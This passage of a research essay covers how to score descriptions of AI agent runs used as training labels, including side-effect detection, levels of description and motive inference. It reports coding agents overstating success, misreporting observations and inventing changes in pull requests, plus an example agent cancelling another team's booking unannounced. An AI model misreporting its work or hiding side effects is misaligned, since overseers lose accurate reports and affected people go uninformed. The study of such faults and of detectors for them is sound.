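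All four judges in the table did better than flagging every run, which would again score 12.2%. Their ranking means very little, though, because only 19 of the 292 runs had a side effect. A judge that flags 21 runs and is right about 6 of them has an F1 of 30%. If it were right about 7, its F1 would be 35%, the highest in the table.

F1 also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a judge makes. A judge that flags 101 runs and is right about 18 has an F1 of 30% too. The first judge misses 13 of the 19 side effects, while the second misses only one but raises 83 false alarms. Subramanian reports only the F1 for side effects, so we can't tell which of the two Opus 5.5 resembles.

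The test itself may explain some of the poor results. Subramanian's judges saw no screenshots. They saw at most 400 characters of the agent's reasoning at each step and a shortened text version of the final page, so they may have been unable to see a harmful change on an earlier page. The labels may also contribute. Two experts who labelled the same sample of runs agreed on success in 89.3% of them, but Lù and colleagues give no such figure for side effects, and people could reasonably disagree about which actions "could" lead to one.

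More importantly, these judges compare a trajectory with a goal, and none of them is given a description. To catch an omission, a judge has to identify an event as a side effect and then check whether the description mentions it. The second step is ordinary entailment and presumably easier, but these tests don't measure it.

A failure at the first step is enough to make weighted coverage useless. If the judge doesn't recognise the cancellation as a side effect and gives it a weight of zero, P and Q both score 1.00. Suppose the judge finds 6 out of 19 side effects, like the first judge above. Over many runs like this one, descriptions like P would have an average score of

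6/19 × 0.44 + 13/19 × 1.00 = 0.82

instead of 0.44. False alarms do damage too. If the judge mistakes the search for rooms (e2) for a side effect and gives it a weight of 5, Q's score drops to 9/14, or 0.64, although its author left out nothing that matters.

A scorer could probably do better by asking whether the request called for the change made in each event, instead of asking one question about the whole run. Checking every step worked well in Mohammadi's test, but the faults in that test were planted violations of known rules.

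Keeping the agent's own comments separate from the record of its actions would also help. In one run that Lù and colleagues examined, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then said it had succeeded. The judge accepted this claim even though it had the list of actions.

If several teachers describe the same run, the scorer can also use their descriptions to find side effects. Once Q's author mentions the cancellation (e4) and the scorer confirms it in the log, the scorer can mark down P for leaving it out. One candid teacher is enough, unless the scorer weights events by how many teachers mention them, because a side effect that nearly everyone leaves out would then count for almost nothing.

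## Descriptions at the wrong level or scope

A description can mention every side effect and still be a poor label for a run. Description B ("organised the team's week") is too coarse for someone who asked about one room, and C ("clicked Confirm twice") is too fine. B also claims more than the agent did, which is a separate fault that can occur at any level of detail.

### Two rules for one edit

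In the word-editing task of Nguyen and colleagues, a description can have a reasonable level of detail but the wrong scope. The agent edits a word by writing a regular expression, a short search-and-replace formula. Suppose the formula replaces every n with c, turning "embolden" into "emboldec". The description "replace the last letter with c" is also true of this edit and just as detailed as the correct one.

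Training on that sentence teaches the agent the wrong rule, because the update makes the formula that replaces n more likely the next time the agent reads "replace the last letter with c". The agent would then leave "table" unchanged, because it has no n, and would change "nation" to "catioc" instead of "natioc".

The teacher also sees the same formula applied to four other random dictionary words, which helps rule out the last-letter version. Even an unchanged word helps, because the last-letter rule would have changed any word that didn't already end in c.

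How well this works depends on how often the rival rules disagree. These two agree on a word only if its sole n is the last letter, or if it has no n and ends in c. If that holds for 6% of words, all four extra words fail to separate the rules about once in 77,000 cases. But "replace the first n with c" agrees with the agent's rule on every word that has at most one n. If that is 85% of words, the four extra words fail to separate those two rules 52% of the time. The extra words therefore tend to remove rules that would often give the wrong result and leave those that rarely would, which are less harmful as labels.

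Describing the office agent's behavior is harder because an observer usually sees only one run. If Room B was both the first room on the list and the largest, then "took the first room on the list" and "took the largest room" are both true, but each would teach the agent something different about other lists. A second run helps only if the agent follows the same rule again, which is guaranteed for a regular expression but not for a trained agent. "Booked Room B" is a safer description, though the agent learns less from it.

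### Vocabulary, focus and detail

The level of a description has several parts that can vary independently. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, worked with a robot that drives around office buildings and narrates its routes. They describe each narration by three settings:

| Dimension | What it changes | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | the vocabulary | map coordinates; angles, distances and times; left and right turns; named places |
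| Locality | the part of the route | the whole route; one building or floor; the area around one landmark |
| Specificity | the number of details | one overall statement; one statement per floor; every leg of the route |

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible accounts of each route. For a trip from a third-floor office to a seventh-floor one, a researcher might choose named places, the whole route and every leg. The resulting account lists the corridor, elevator, bridge, kitchen and so on in seven short clauses. A person who walked with the robot on the seventh floor might want only the totals, and gets "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

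The researcher's account is longer but uses more abstract vocabulary, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two is finer. C is similarly mixed, with vocabulary as concrete as possible but hardly any detail. Someone who calls C "too fine" is objecting to its vocabulary, and adding forty more clicks to the description wouldn't address that objection.

Neither account of the route entails the other, because a reader can't work out the distance from the named places, or places such as the kitchen from the distance. If a scorer used the seven clauses as its list of events, the short account would score 1 for support and 0 for coverage, even though it answers its reader's question exactly. A scorer therefore has to list events at the level the reader asked for.

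Another advantage of the short account is that the words "on the 7th floor" show it covers only part of the route, whereas description A doesn't indicate where it stops.

Rosenthal and colleagues generated all 36 accounts for each of 24 routes and found that the detailed ones had 55 to 104 words and the most general ones 10 to 18. This shows that the settings change the text, but the researchers didn't test whether readers preferred the accounts made for them. Their program fills in templates from the recorded route, so its accounts can be unhelpful but can't easily claim more than the record supports, whereas a human teacher's can.

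### Grading answers by level

Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues (2024), in *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience*, give partial credit in a way that takes level into account. They tested a system that answers questions about a household robot's past, such as what it did on a certain day. A judge compares each answer with a reference answer and puts it in one of seven categories:

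| Category | Meaning | Counts as correct | Counts as at least partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | means the same as the reference | yes | yes |
| Correctly summarised | shorter, but keeps every relevant fact | yes | yes |
| Correct, too much information | true, but more specific than necessary | yes | yes |
| Partially correct, too much information | partly right, with extra details that are wrong | no | yes |
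| Partially correct, missing | partly right, but lacks relevant facts | no | yes |
| Wrong | could be an answer, but fits nothing above | no | no |
| No answer | empty, irrelevant or the result of an error | no | no |

The results are two percentages. If C of N answers are correct and P are at least partially correct, then

S_c = 100 × C / N and S_p = 100 × P / N

Every correct answer also counts towards P, so S_p can't be lower than S_c.

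With accurate records of the robot's actions and surroundings, and one worked example in its instructions, the system scored 48% on S_c and 74% on S_p for histories of five episodes. For histories of 100 episodes, spanning up to two months, it scored 34% and 62%. The difference between S_p and S_c combines answers that leave something out with answers that add something false. S_c likewise includes summaries and overly detailed answers without distinguishing them. The categories would be more useful for training than the percentages, since a teacher who omits things needs different advice from one who embellishes.

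A rival system, ReMEmbR, scored 10% and 30% on the short histories. It typically retrieved single actions, such as picking up a mug, when the question was about a larger task, such as preparing breakfast, so many of its failures came from retrieving events at the wrong level.

GPT-4o did most of the sorting. On 200 answers it agreed with human labels 88% of the time, with an F1 of 0.89 for correct answers, 0.84 for partially correct ones and 0.91 for wrong ones. These figures merge the seven categories into broader ones, so they don't show whether GPT-4o can tell a good summary from an answer with too much detail. People find the intermediate cases difficult too. Two of the researchers agreed at κ = 0.66 on 110 answers, compared with 0.91 on 68 answers when they considered only correct and wrong.

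For the room booking, the right category depends on the question, so the categories distinguish the faults of A and D only once someone asks one. If the question is whether the agent found a room for Tuesday, A ("booked Room B and invited five colleagues") is correct with too much information. If the question is how the agent got the room, A is partially correct with a relevant fact missing. For that second question, D, which reports the cancellation and makes up a reason for it, is partially correct with too much information, assuming the judge treats the reason as wrong.

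### A score on a task tree

A scorer could measure level more directly by arranging the work as a tree, with larger tasks above the smaller ones that they consist of. For the room booking, the tree might look like this:

- organise the team's week
  - arrange Tuesday's meeting
    - get a room
      - events e1 to e5
        - single clicks, including two on "Confirm"
    - invite five colleagues (e6)
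  - arrange the other days' meetings (not done)

The scorer finds the requested level on the tree, finds the description, and counts three things:

- u, the number of steps from the requested level up to the description
- d, the number of steps from the requested level down to the description
- o, the number of steps by which the description lies above the largest task that the agent finished

The score could then be

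score = exp(−(a·u + b·d + c·o))

where a, b and c set the penalties for being too coarse, being too fine and overreaching. This formula is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it on real descriptions. With a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and c = 1, and "get a room" as the requested level, it gives:

| Description | u | d | o | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "got a room for Tuesday" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "arranged Tuesday's meeting" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
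| B: "organised the team's week" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| C: "clicked Confirm twice" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |

B and C are both two steps from the requested level, so a single count of steps would not distinguish them. Separate counts also show which part of the score depends on the reader. If a manager asked about the whole week, B would be at the right level but would still score only 0.37 because it overreaches. "Arranged Tuesday's meeting" would score 0.82 because it is one step too fine but entirely true.

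The score has gaps. "Got a room for Tuesday" receives full marks even though it omits the cancellation, so the scorer would also need weighted coverage. C is hard to place because almost any task on a computer has a "Confirm" button somewhere below it. The number of steps also depends on who draws the tree. If someone inserts "find a venue" between the meeting and the room, B moves one step further away even though its wording is the same.

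Bärmann and colleagues use a related measure that doesn't count steps. Their robot's memory is a tree in which each node summarises a stretch of time, and a language model opens the nodes it needs to answer a question. To check whether it opened the right ones, they compare each node with the episode that the question is about:

match = max(0, (share of the node's time inside the episode − b) / (1 − b))

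where b is the episode's share of the whole history. Suppose the history lasts 100 minutes and the episode 10, so b is 0.1. The top node, which covers everything, gets a match of 0. A 20-minute node that contains the episode gets (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.44, and a node that covers exactly the episode gets 1. Extra layers in the tree don't affect any of these values.

However, a node covering only two minutes in the middle of the episode also gets 1, because the measure penalises nodes that are too broad but not ones that are too narrow. This suits its purpose of evaluating the search rather than the wording of the answer, but a scorer for descriptions would need a second term to penalise those that are too narrow.

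Some summaries in the same memory tree were true but too vague to guide a search. A model that searches by reading summaries can't tell from "performed various actions" whether a node contains what it needs. In tests with a real robot, problems in building the tree, including misleading or overly broad summaries, contributed to 7 of the 20 faulty answers.

### Claiming more than the work established

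Overreach is common when coding agents report on their own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examines real conversations from public software projects. The study began with claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. Two researchers sorted 339 of them, some into more than one category:

| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
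|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", although some controls on the page still lacked the new dropdown |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | 14 pending to-do files, when the agent had added four to an existing six |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | a guess about why audio was silent, presented as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | a fix that was "already on that PR", although the pull request had merged before the fix existed |

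In many of these cases the agent had done real work but claimed a broader outcome than that work justified. The overstated successes show three ways this happens.

In 110 claims, the agent had finished only part of a larger task. In the dropdown example, the agent updated one form and the program compiled, but the page had separate controls for adding and editing entries. On a task tree, the claim "all changes are in place" is one step above the work the agent finished, as B is.

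In another 71 claims, agents said the software would work under conditions it didn't handle. One agent raised the default number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every serious finding. But the page always requested 100 results, so the default never applied. A task tree wouldn't catch this error, since the agent completed the step it described. The error is more like the one in the word-editing task, where a statement is true in one case but not in others.

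In 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of a further effect. (Some claims count under more than one of these three headings, so the figures add up to 237 instead of 235.) One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The study suggests describing the same work at the same level but claiming only what the test established, by giving the result, mentioning the stand-in, and adding that startup in the real program still needs to be checked.

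The collection contains only claims that users noticed and agents admitted, so it can't be used to estimate how common each type is in general. To estimate overall frequency, the researchers annotated a separate sample of 435 reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.2%) and three or more in 57.

They also built a detector from their categories. FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into checkable claims, compare each with the record of the agent's work up to that point, and return a verdict with the evidence for it. The baseline was the same model with the same records and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The study reports the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

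| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.9% | 67.9% |
| Average of the F1 for both classes | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Listing the claims and checking each against the record seems to work much better than an open request, but the comparison doesn't isolate which part of the method helped. The researchers also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector. In one disagreement, a page was described as having "infinite scroll" when it had a "Load more" button, and only FaithDetector caught the error. In another case, FaithDetector was too strict. An agent reported that an installation had created a file, as such installations normally do, and FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

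A detector this strict could push agents towards the opposite scope error, in which a report claims less than the agent achieved. In one case, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but one of these, a chart button, had received only the supporting code. A good correction keeps the other six and points out the missing one. Withdrawing the whole claim would also pass a check for false statements, but readers would no longer know about the six completed tooltips. The study therefore proposes testing any scoring method on three reports of identical work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. Only the score for the report should change, while the score for the work should stay the same. A method that scores only whether claims are supported would fail this test because it can't separate the accurate report from the cautious one.

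### Mismatched pull requests

Pull request descriptions can cover too much or too little. Among the misaligned descriptions that Gong and colleagues sorted by type, invented changes were about twice as common as omitted ones, and 18.8% of the descriptions were placeholders or generic text.

The most common fault varies between agents. Of Copilot's misaligned descriptions, 74.0% claimed changes that were missing from the code, while 52.8% of Cursor's understated the scope of the changes. Understatement was also the most common fault when the task was to reorganise existing code (40.5%). Making every agent more cautious would therefore improve Copilot's descriptions but make Cursor's worse.

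Developers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests that the automatic check had flagged as inconsistent, compared with 80.0% of the others. The flagged pull requests that were accepted also took longer to merge, averaging 55.8 hours compared with 16.0. Most of the difference in acceptance comes from one agent, so it doesn't by itself show that reviewers reject pull requests for bad descriptions. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and developers accepted only 3.4% of those, compared with 59.4% of its others. For the other four agents combined, developers accepted about 62% of flagged pull requests, compared with about 83% of unflagged ones when weighted to the same mix of agents.

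Some of Copilot's flagged pull requests were probably unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check whether a pull request contains any changes and to look for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". A reviewer who rejects an empty pull request is reacting to the missing code. The link between flags and rejection remained after Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but they don't claim that the descriptions caused the rejections.

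The pull request check flagged only 1.7% of all the pull requests, while 37.2% of work reports had an unfaithful claim. Much of this difference must come from the methods. The pull request check uses length, file types and general wording, so it could not detect that a search page does not use a new default. The study of work reports counts any report with a single unsupported claim, however good the rest of the report is.

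### The right level for whom?

Robot narration systems usually let the reader choose the level of detail. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) offers an alert mode for things that need the user's attention, an information mode that summarises events without numbers, and a debugging mode that includes everything. For the room booking, the alert might mention only the cancelled meeting. The system is also designed not to repeat what it has already told the user, so the right description also depends on what the reader has heard. A manager who already knows that every room was taken doesn't need to read about the search.

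When nobody specifies a level, people choose one themselves. According to action identification theory, which the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner set out in 1987, a person can think of the same action at many levels, from moving a finger to keeping a promise. Vallacher, Wegner and Somoza (1989) say people naturally incline towards the higher, more meaningful levels, though concern with performing well can make people think about the details instead.

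The theory concerns people's own actions and may not apply to someone watching an agent. If it does, teachers would tend to describe smooth runs by their purpose and difficult ones step by step. General descriptions would then mostly accompany successful runs, and detailed ones would mostly accompany clumsy runs, so the agent might learn to act clumsily whenever a request is detailed. Asking all teachers to describe runs at the same level would prevent this.

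In learning from descriptions, each description has to work as a request, so the right level is the one at which people will make requests. In the navigation task of Nguyen and colleagues, requests averaged 26 words for a route of about six actions, so a teacher there should describe a run at roughly that length. An office agent that will receive both "sort out Tuesday's meeting" and "book Room B" needs descriptions at both levels. A teacher could supply several descriptions of the same run, but each would need its own requested level, or the scorer would mark down all but one.

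That standard works better for the agent than for the people its actions affect. Someone asking for a room would rarely mention cancelling another team's meeting, but that team needs to know about the cancellation. A scorer with only one description per run must choose which of these uses to prioritize, and that choice can't be reduced to a formula.

Whether a description overreaches depends much less on the reader. "Organised the team's week" is false whether a manager or an engineer reads it. The main exception is a claim whose scope depends on the request. In one of the coding cases, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". That would have been accurate if the user had asked it to prepare the changes, but the user wanted them in an existing pull request, and they weren't there.

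## Claims about intent that the trajectory does not show

Description D states that the agent cancelled the other team's room booking "because their meeting mattered less". The log confirms the cancellation, but several different reasons could have produced the same six events, so even a log of every click might not settle whether D is true.

### One action under several descriptions

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man moving his arm up and down, which works a pump that fills a house's water supply. The water contains poison, so he is also poisoning the people who live there. These are all descriptions of one action, but it may be intentional under some of them and not under others. If the man doesn't know about the poison, he is pumping intentionally but not poisoning anyone intentionally. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Oedipus, who with a single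 blow intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father.

In Anscombe's version, the man does know about the poison and wants it to work. He moves his arm to pump, pumps to fill the water supply, and fills the water supply to poison the household. These descriptions then form a series, in which each gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes.

The office agent's click can be described in a similar series. The agent clicked "Confirm" to cancel a calendar entry, cancelled the entry to free Room B, and freed the room to book it. The log shows that these events happened in this order, but each "to" is an inference, though hardly anyone would dispute it here. It is equally true that the click deprived another team of its room, but the agent may not have intended that.

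Anscombe also considers a man who knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. His answer falls outside the range of answers by which she defines intentional action, though she later asks whether people can determine their intentions just by saying what they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), a man who is paid to pump and realises that the water is poisonous does poison the household intentionally, even though he neither intends nor desires the harm. A teacher who writes that the agent "intentionally cancelled their meeting" could therefore mean that it knew whose meeting it was, or that it wanted the meeting gone. The log may confirm that the agent knew, for example if it opened a page with the other team's name on it, but can't confirm that it wanted the meeting gone.

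Before scoring D, a scorer should split it into an act claim ("cancelled the other team's booking") and a motive claim ("did so because their meeting mattered less"). The log supports the act claim but doesn't settle the motive claim. A scorer should also split verbs that combine an act with a motive. For example, "hid the cancellation" combines "didn't tell the other team" with "so that they wouldn't find out", and the log shows only the first.

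### Three ways to score an undetermined motive

A scorer can count the motive claim as false, ignore it or give it partial credit. The table shows the results for D and for description Q with D's reason added, which reads "cancelled another team's booking of Room B because their meeting mattered less, booked it and invited five colleagues".

| Treatment of the motive | D: support | D: F1 | Q with D's reason: support | Q with D's reason: F1 |
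|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as false | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Ignored | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Gets a credit of 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

The choice barely affects D's F1, because D's low coverage, one event in six, dominates the score. It matters more for Q, which has an F1 of 0.67 without any stated reason. If the scorer ignores motives, a teacher can add any motive to Q, even "because it disliked the other team", and the F1 stays at 0.67.

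Counting the motive as false prevents this, but it scores D the same as descriptions that are plainly wrong. For example, "cancelled the booking because the other team asked it to" contradicts a log that includes every message the agent received and shows none from the other team, whereas D's reason is only a guess. A strict scorer would also penalise "searched the calendar to find a free room", even though that is about as safe as a motive claim can be.

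Partial credit makes these distinctions, and its effect on teachers is easy to work out. If a description has n claims with an average credit of s, adding a claim with credit p changes the average to

(n·s + p) / (n + 1)

This is higher than s only if p is higher than s. Adding a guess that is less than certain therefore lowers the support score of a teacher whose claims are all true, while adding plausible motives raises the score of one whose claims are mostly false. B ("organised the team's week") has a support of 0, so adding even "because someone asked it to arrange a meeting" would raise its score. To prevent this, a scorer could leave motives out of the support score and score them separately.

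### Working backwards from actions to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, offer a way to set the credit. Planning starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each goal:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

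The last factor is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has seen the actions. The first factor is based on the assumption that the agent usually picks good actions for its goal but sometimes slips. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). An action has a higher value if the agent should need less effort to reach its goal after taking it. If β is high, the agent almost always takes the best route. If β is zero, the agent acts at random, so its actions are no evidence of its goal.

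D's reason isn't quite a goal, since it concerns how the agent chose which booking to cancel. But the same rule works for any motives that make different actions likely. Take two candidates with equal priors:

- *importance*: the agent weighed the meetings and cancelled the least important one
- *first on the list*: the agent cancelled the first booking it came to

If the calendar displays who is attending each meeting, the agent has no need to look anything up, and the two motives predict the log equally well. Each then gets a probability of 0.50. Now suppose that the calendar hides the attendee lists and the agent opened them before cancelling. If it would do that 60% of the time under *importance* and 10% of the time under *first on the list*, and the rest of the log is equally likely under both, the probability of *importance* is

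(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.86

Something the agent didn't do can also be evidence. If the lists were hidden and the agent left them closed, the two likelihoods are 0.4 and 0.9, so *importance* drops to 0.31. People reason the same way about mazes. In one experiment by Baker and colleagues, viewers saw an agent walk around a wall. They thought the agent was less likely to be heading for a goal just behind the wall when the wall had a gap in it than when it was solid.

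The 0.50 in the first case is the prior, unchanged by anything in the log. With ten equally good candidates instead of two, the same claim would get 0.10. D's credit for an unsupported reason therefore depends on how many alternatives the scorer thought of.

### When the list or the assumptions are wrong

The probabilities add up to 1 across the listed motives, even if the real one is missing. Perhaps the agent opened the attendee lists only to copy email addresses for its own invitations, and then cancelled the first booking. If this third motive also makes opening the lists 60% likely, adding it with an equal prior reduces *importance* from 0.86 to 0.46. If it was the real motive, a scorer that left it out would give D nearly full credit for a false claim.

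The scorer can't tell from the result that a motive is missing, because only the ratio of the likelihoods matters. If the whole log has probability 0.006 under one motive and 0.001 under another, the first motive gets the same 0.86 as it would with likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.1. The scorer should also check whether any candidate motive explains the log well. It could reserve some probability for "something else", although it would then have to guess how likely the log is under a motive nobody has named.

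Adding more motives doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Baker and colleagues point out, an infinite number of goals can explain any behaviour, and a complicated goal can always fit better than a simple one. They therefore give complicated goals lower priors and look for the same pattern in several runs. Someone who makes one detour past a shop on the way home may have wandered, but if they pass it from three different starting points, they probably meant to go there. Similarly, if the office agent cancels the smallest meeting in run after run, whichever room it is in, the explanation *first on the list* becomes hard to believe.

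Habit is a less obvious way for a trained agent to violate the rationality assumption. If the agent opens attendee lists in 60% of its runs regardless of what it does next, both likelihoods are 0.6 and *importance* returns to 0.50. A scorer can only discover the habit from other runs. The maze models also assume that the agent knows its surroundings perfectly, but an office agent might not know that the booking belonged to anyone.

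The evidence for inverse planning is that it predicts people's judgments well. Sixteen people watched dots move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked goals each dot was heading for. The best model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.97, but a simple rule that used only the latest move reached 0.96. The model's advantage was larger when people judged the goal at an earlier point of a completed path (0.95 against 0.91).

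In a third experiment, people predicted an agent's next route after seeing where it had made detours. A model that allowed for intermediate goals reached 0.96, up from 0.58 in the second experiment. The best model from the first two experiments, which allowed the agent to change its mind, dropped to 0.54. The right kind of goal therefore depended on the task, and a scorer for descriptions would have to choose it in advance. Even a scorer that fit perfectly would only give a motive as much credit as a typical human observer would, and that observer might make the same mistake as the teacher who wrote D.

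### Would the agent have acted the same way anyway?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by what the agent would do if a particular outcome were going to happen anyway. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew it would happen.

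For the formal version, let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative it could have followed, and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intended the outcomes in Y if some alternative satisfies

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with Y fixed at the values π would have given it

and no smaller set would do. Someone may donate to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax, and might not donate for any one of these reasons alone. Y then has to contain all three. The condition about smaller sets excludes the charity's newsletter, which the donor also receives but which played no part in the decision. (The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intended each outcome.)

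We could apply this to the room booking by rerunning the agent in a calendar where Room B will be free anyway. If it no longer cancels the booking, it originally did so to free the room. In another run, the other team has already decided not to meet, but its booking still blocks Room B. If the agent still cancels the booking, it wasn't trying to stop their meeting.

Under a related test from Anscombe, someone can't be doing one thing in order to achieve another if they accept that the first won't lead to the second. If the agent learns that cancelling won't free the room, perhaps because of building work, and cancels anyway, it must have some other purpose.

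D's reason doesn't fit the definition directly, because the importance of the other meeting was a fact before the agent acted, not an outcome of the cancellation. The closest equivalent would be to change that fact, for example by putting a board meeting in Room B and a casual chat in Room C. If the agent still cancels the Room B booking, D is probably wrong. If it cancels the Room C booking instead, D becomes more plausible, though the agent might only have looked for the shortest meeting.

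A scorer can't run any of these tests with a single trajectory. It has to change the environment and run the agent again, probably several times, since trained agents don't always do the same thing twice. Ward and colleagues also assume that the observer and the agent agree on what causes what. They prove that changes in behaviour reveal the agent's intentions exactly if the agent makes the best possible choice after every change to its environment and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real agents meet these conditions approximately at best. Checking every possible set of outcomes isn't feasible either.

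The test can still be informative. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to collect a coin, usually at the right end. Other researchers trained one agent on these usual levels and another on levels with coins in many places. When they put a coin directly in front of the first agent, it kept running to the end of the level, so it had never intended to get the coin. The second agent changed course for the coin. On the usual levels, both agents would run right and get the coin, so a teacher who watched only those levels could write "ran to the right to get the coin" about either.

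A test on GPT-4 gave a less clear result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives, since it stopped when the user already had that knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, a note that Room B will be free anyway might also remind the office agent to check who had booked the room.

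### Recognising accidents on video

Whether an agent meant to do something is a simpler question than why it did it. *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (Epstein, Chen and Vondrick, 2019) collected 20,338 clips from YouTube compilations of mishaps such as falls and missed jumps. Online workers marked when things started to go wrong. Models then classified one-second pieces of video as intentional, unintentional or the transition between the two. The best model was right 64.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

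The models also had to find the moment when things started to go wrong. The best model came within a second of a marked moment in 75.9% of the videos, and a fourth worker did so in 88.0%. Always guessing the same typical position in the clip scored 53.1%, so the task is easier than it looks. When the guess had to be within a quarter of a second, the best model scored 46.7% and the fourth worker 62.1%.

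These results concern whether the action went as planned. The labels don't record what the person had planned, so a model that spots every fall might still not be able to tell whether someone was jumping for fun or for a bet. The workers also judged intention by watching, as a teacher would, and nobody asked the people in the videos. Epstein and colleagues note that playback speed strongly affects these judgments, since sitting down slowly looks deliberate while dropping into a seat looks like an accident. Teachers who review recordings at different speeds might therefore disagree about the same run.

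Accidents are probably harder to recognise in software logs than when watching a person. Someone who slips waves their arms, but clicking a calendar entry by mistake leaves the same record as clicking it on purpose. The agent's next action is often the best clue. An agent that immediately restores a booking probably didn't mean to cancel it, whereas the office agent went on to book the room, which suggests that it cancelled deliberately.

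### The agent's own explanation

Many software agents write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose an agent's log contained the sentence "The other meeting looks less important, so I'll cancel that one." This would fully support the claim that the agent *gave* this reason, but whether it supports the claim that the agent *had* this reason depends on how often the agent writes such sentences when they aren't true.

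By Bayes' rule, if the agent would write that sentence 80% of the time when importance was its real motive and 40% of the time when it wasn't, the sentence raises the probability of that motive from 0.50 to 0.67. If the agent would be equally likely to write such a reasonable sentence whatever its motive, the probability stays at 0.50.

Agents often misreport their own actions, as Smyth and colleagues found with file reviews. That doesn't directly measure how reliably agents report their motives, which are harder to check. But if an agent misreports its actions, there is little reason to trust its account of why it took them, and that account can't be corrected from a log.

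There is some evidence, however, that a model's stated reasoning can match its behaviour. Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", told it that the user would only do so after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once the user had said it. This was an easy case, because the instructions had already supplied both the goal and how to reach it, whereas an office agent that picks one booking out of several has no such text to repeat.

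Anscombe wanted inquiry into intentions to begin with what a person does instead of with the contents of their mind. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, objects that we could learn about intentions through actions even if intentions don't depend on actions, much as we learn about electrons from blips on an instrument. Whichever view is right, a scorer needs to check written reasoning against behaviour. One way is to remove the sentence about importance and let the agent continue from that point. If it cancels the same booking just as often, the sentence probably had little influence on its choice.

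### Does a wrong motive matter for training?

Anscombe imagines a man buying things from a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's basket doesn't match his own list, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. Learning from descriptions uses a record like the detective's as instructions for what to do next time.

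This suggests that a wrong motive may be harmless. If the detective writes "butter, because he is baking a cake", the next shopper will still buy butter, whatever the first one wanted it for. Hindsight relabelling likewise only requires that the run satisfies the new instruction. D can become a reasonable instruction, such as "Cancel the other team's booking, because their meeting matters less." The person making the request now supplies the reason and may well have compared the meetings, while the agent only has to cancel the booking.

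However, requests don't always pair the reason with the action. If the next shopper's list reads "whatever you need for a cake", someone who learned from the detective's notes might come home with only butter. An office agent may later be asked to "book a room, and take another team's only if their meeting matters less". If its training data attached the words "mattered less" to a run in which it cancelled a meeting without comparing anything, it could learn that these words call for cancelling without comparing.

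"Tried to" causes a similar problem. One search followed by a cancellation could be described as "tried to find a room without disturbing anyone". This is hard to disprove, because an attempt doesn't have to succeed or get very far. But an agent that learns from this description may conclude that a single search is enough effort for such a request.

A claim about an agent's motive implies what the agent would have done in other situations. "Ran to the right-hand end" describes only the path through a CoinRun level, while "went to get the coin" also implies that the agent would have turned back if the coin had been behind it. If every training level has its coin at the right-hand end, an agent could learn to run right whenever someone asks it to get the coin. Leaving the word "coin" out of the descriptions would prevent this, but then the agent would never learn the more useful request. Training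 levels with coins in different places would make "get the coin" a sound label, because running right would no longer satisfy it every time.

Such variety doesn't support D if the agent never compares the meetings. The safest label then states the cancellation and leaves out the reason. If the agent does compare the meetings in some runs, the teacher can write "compared the attendee lists and cancelled the smaller meeting", which can be confirmed from the log without guessing what the agent wanted.

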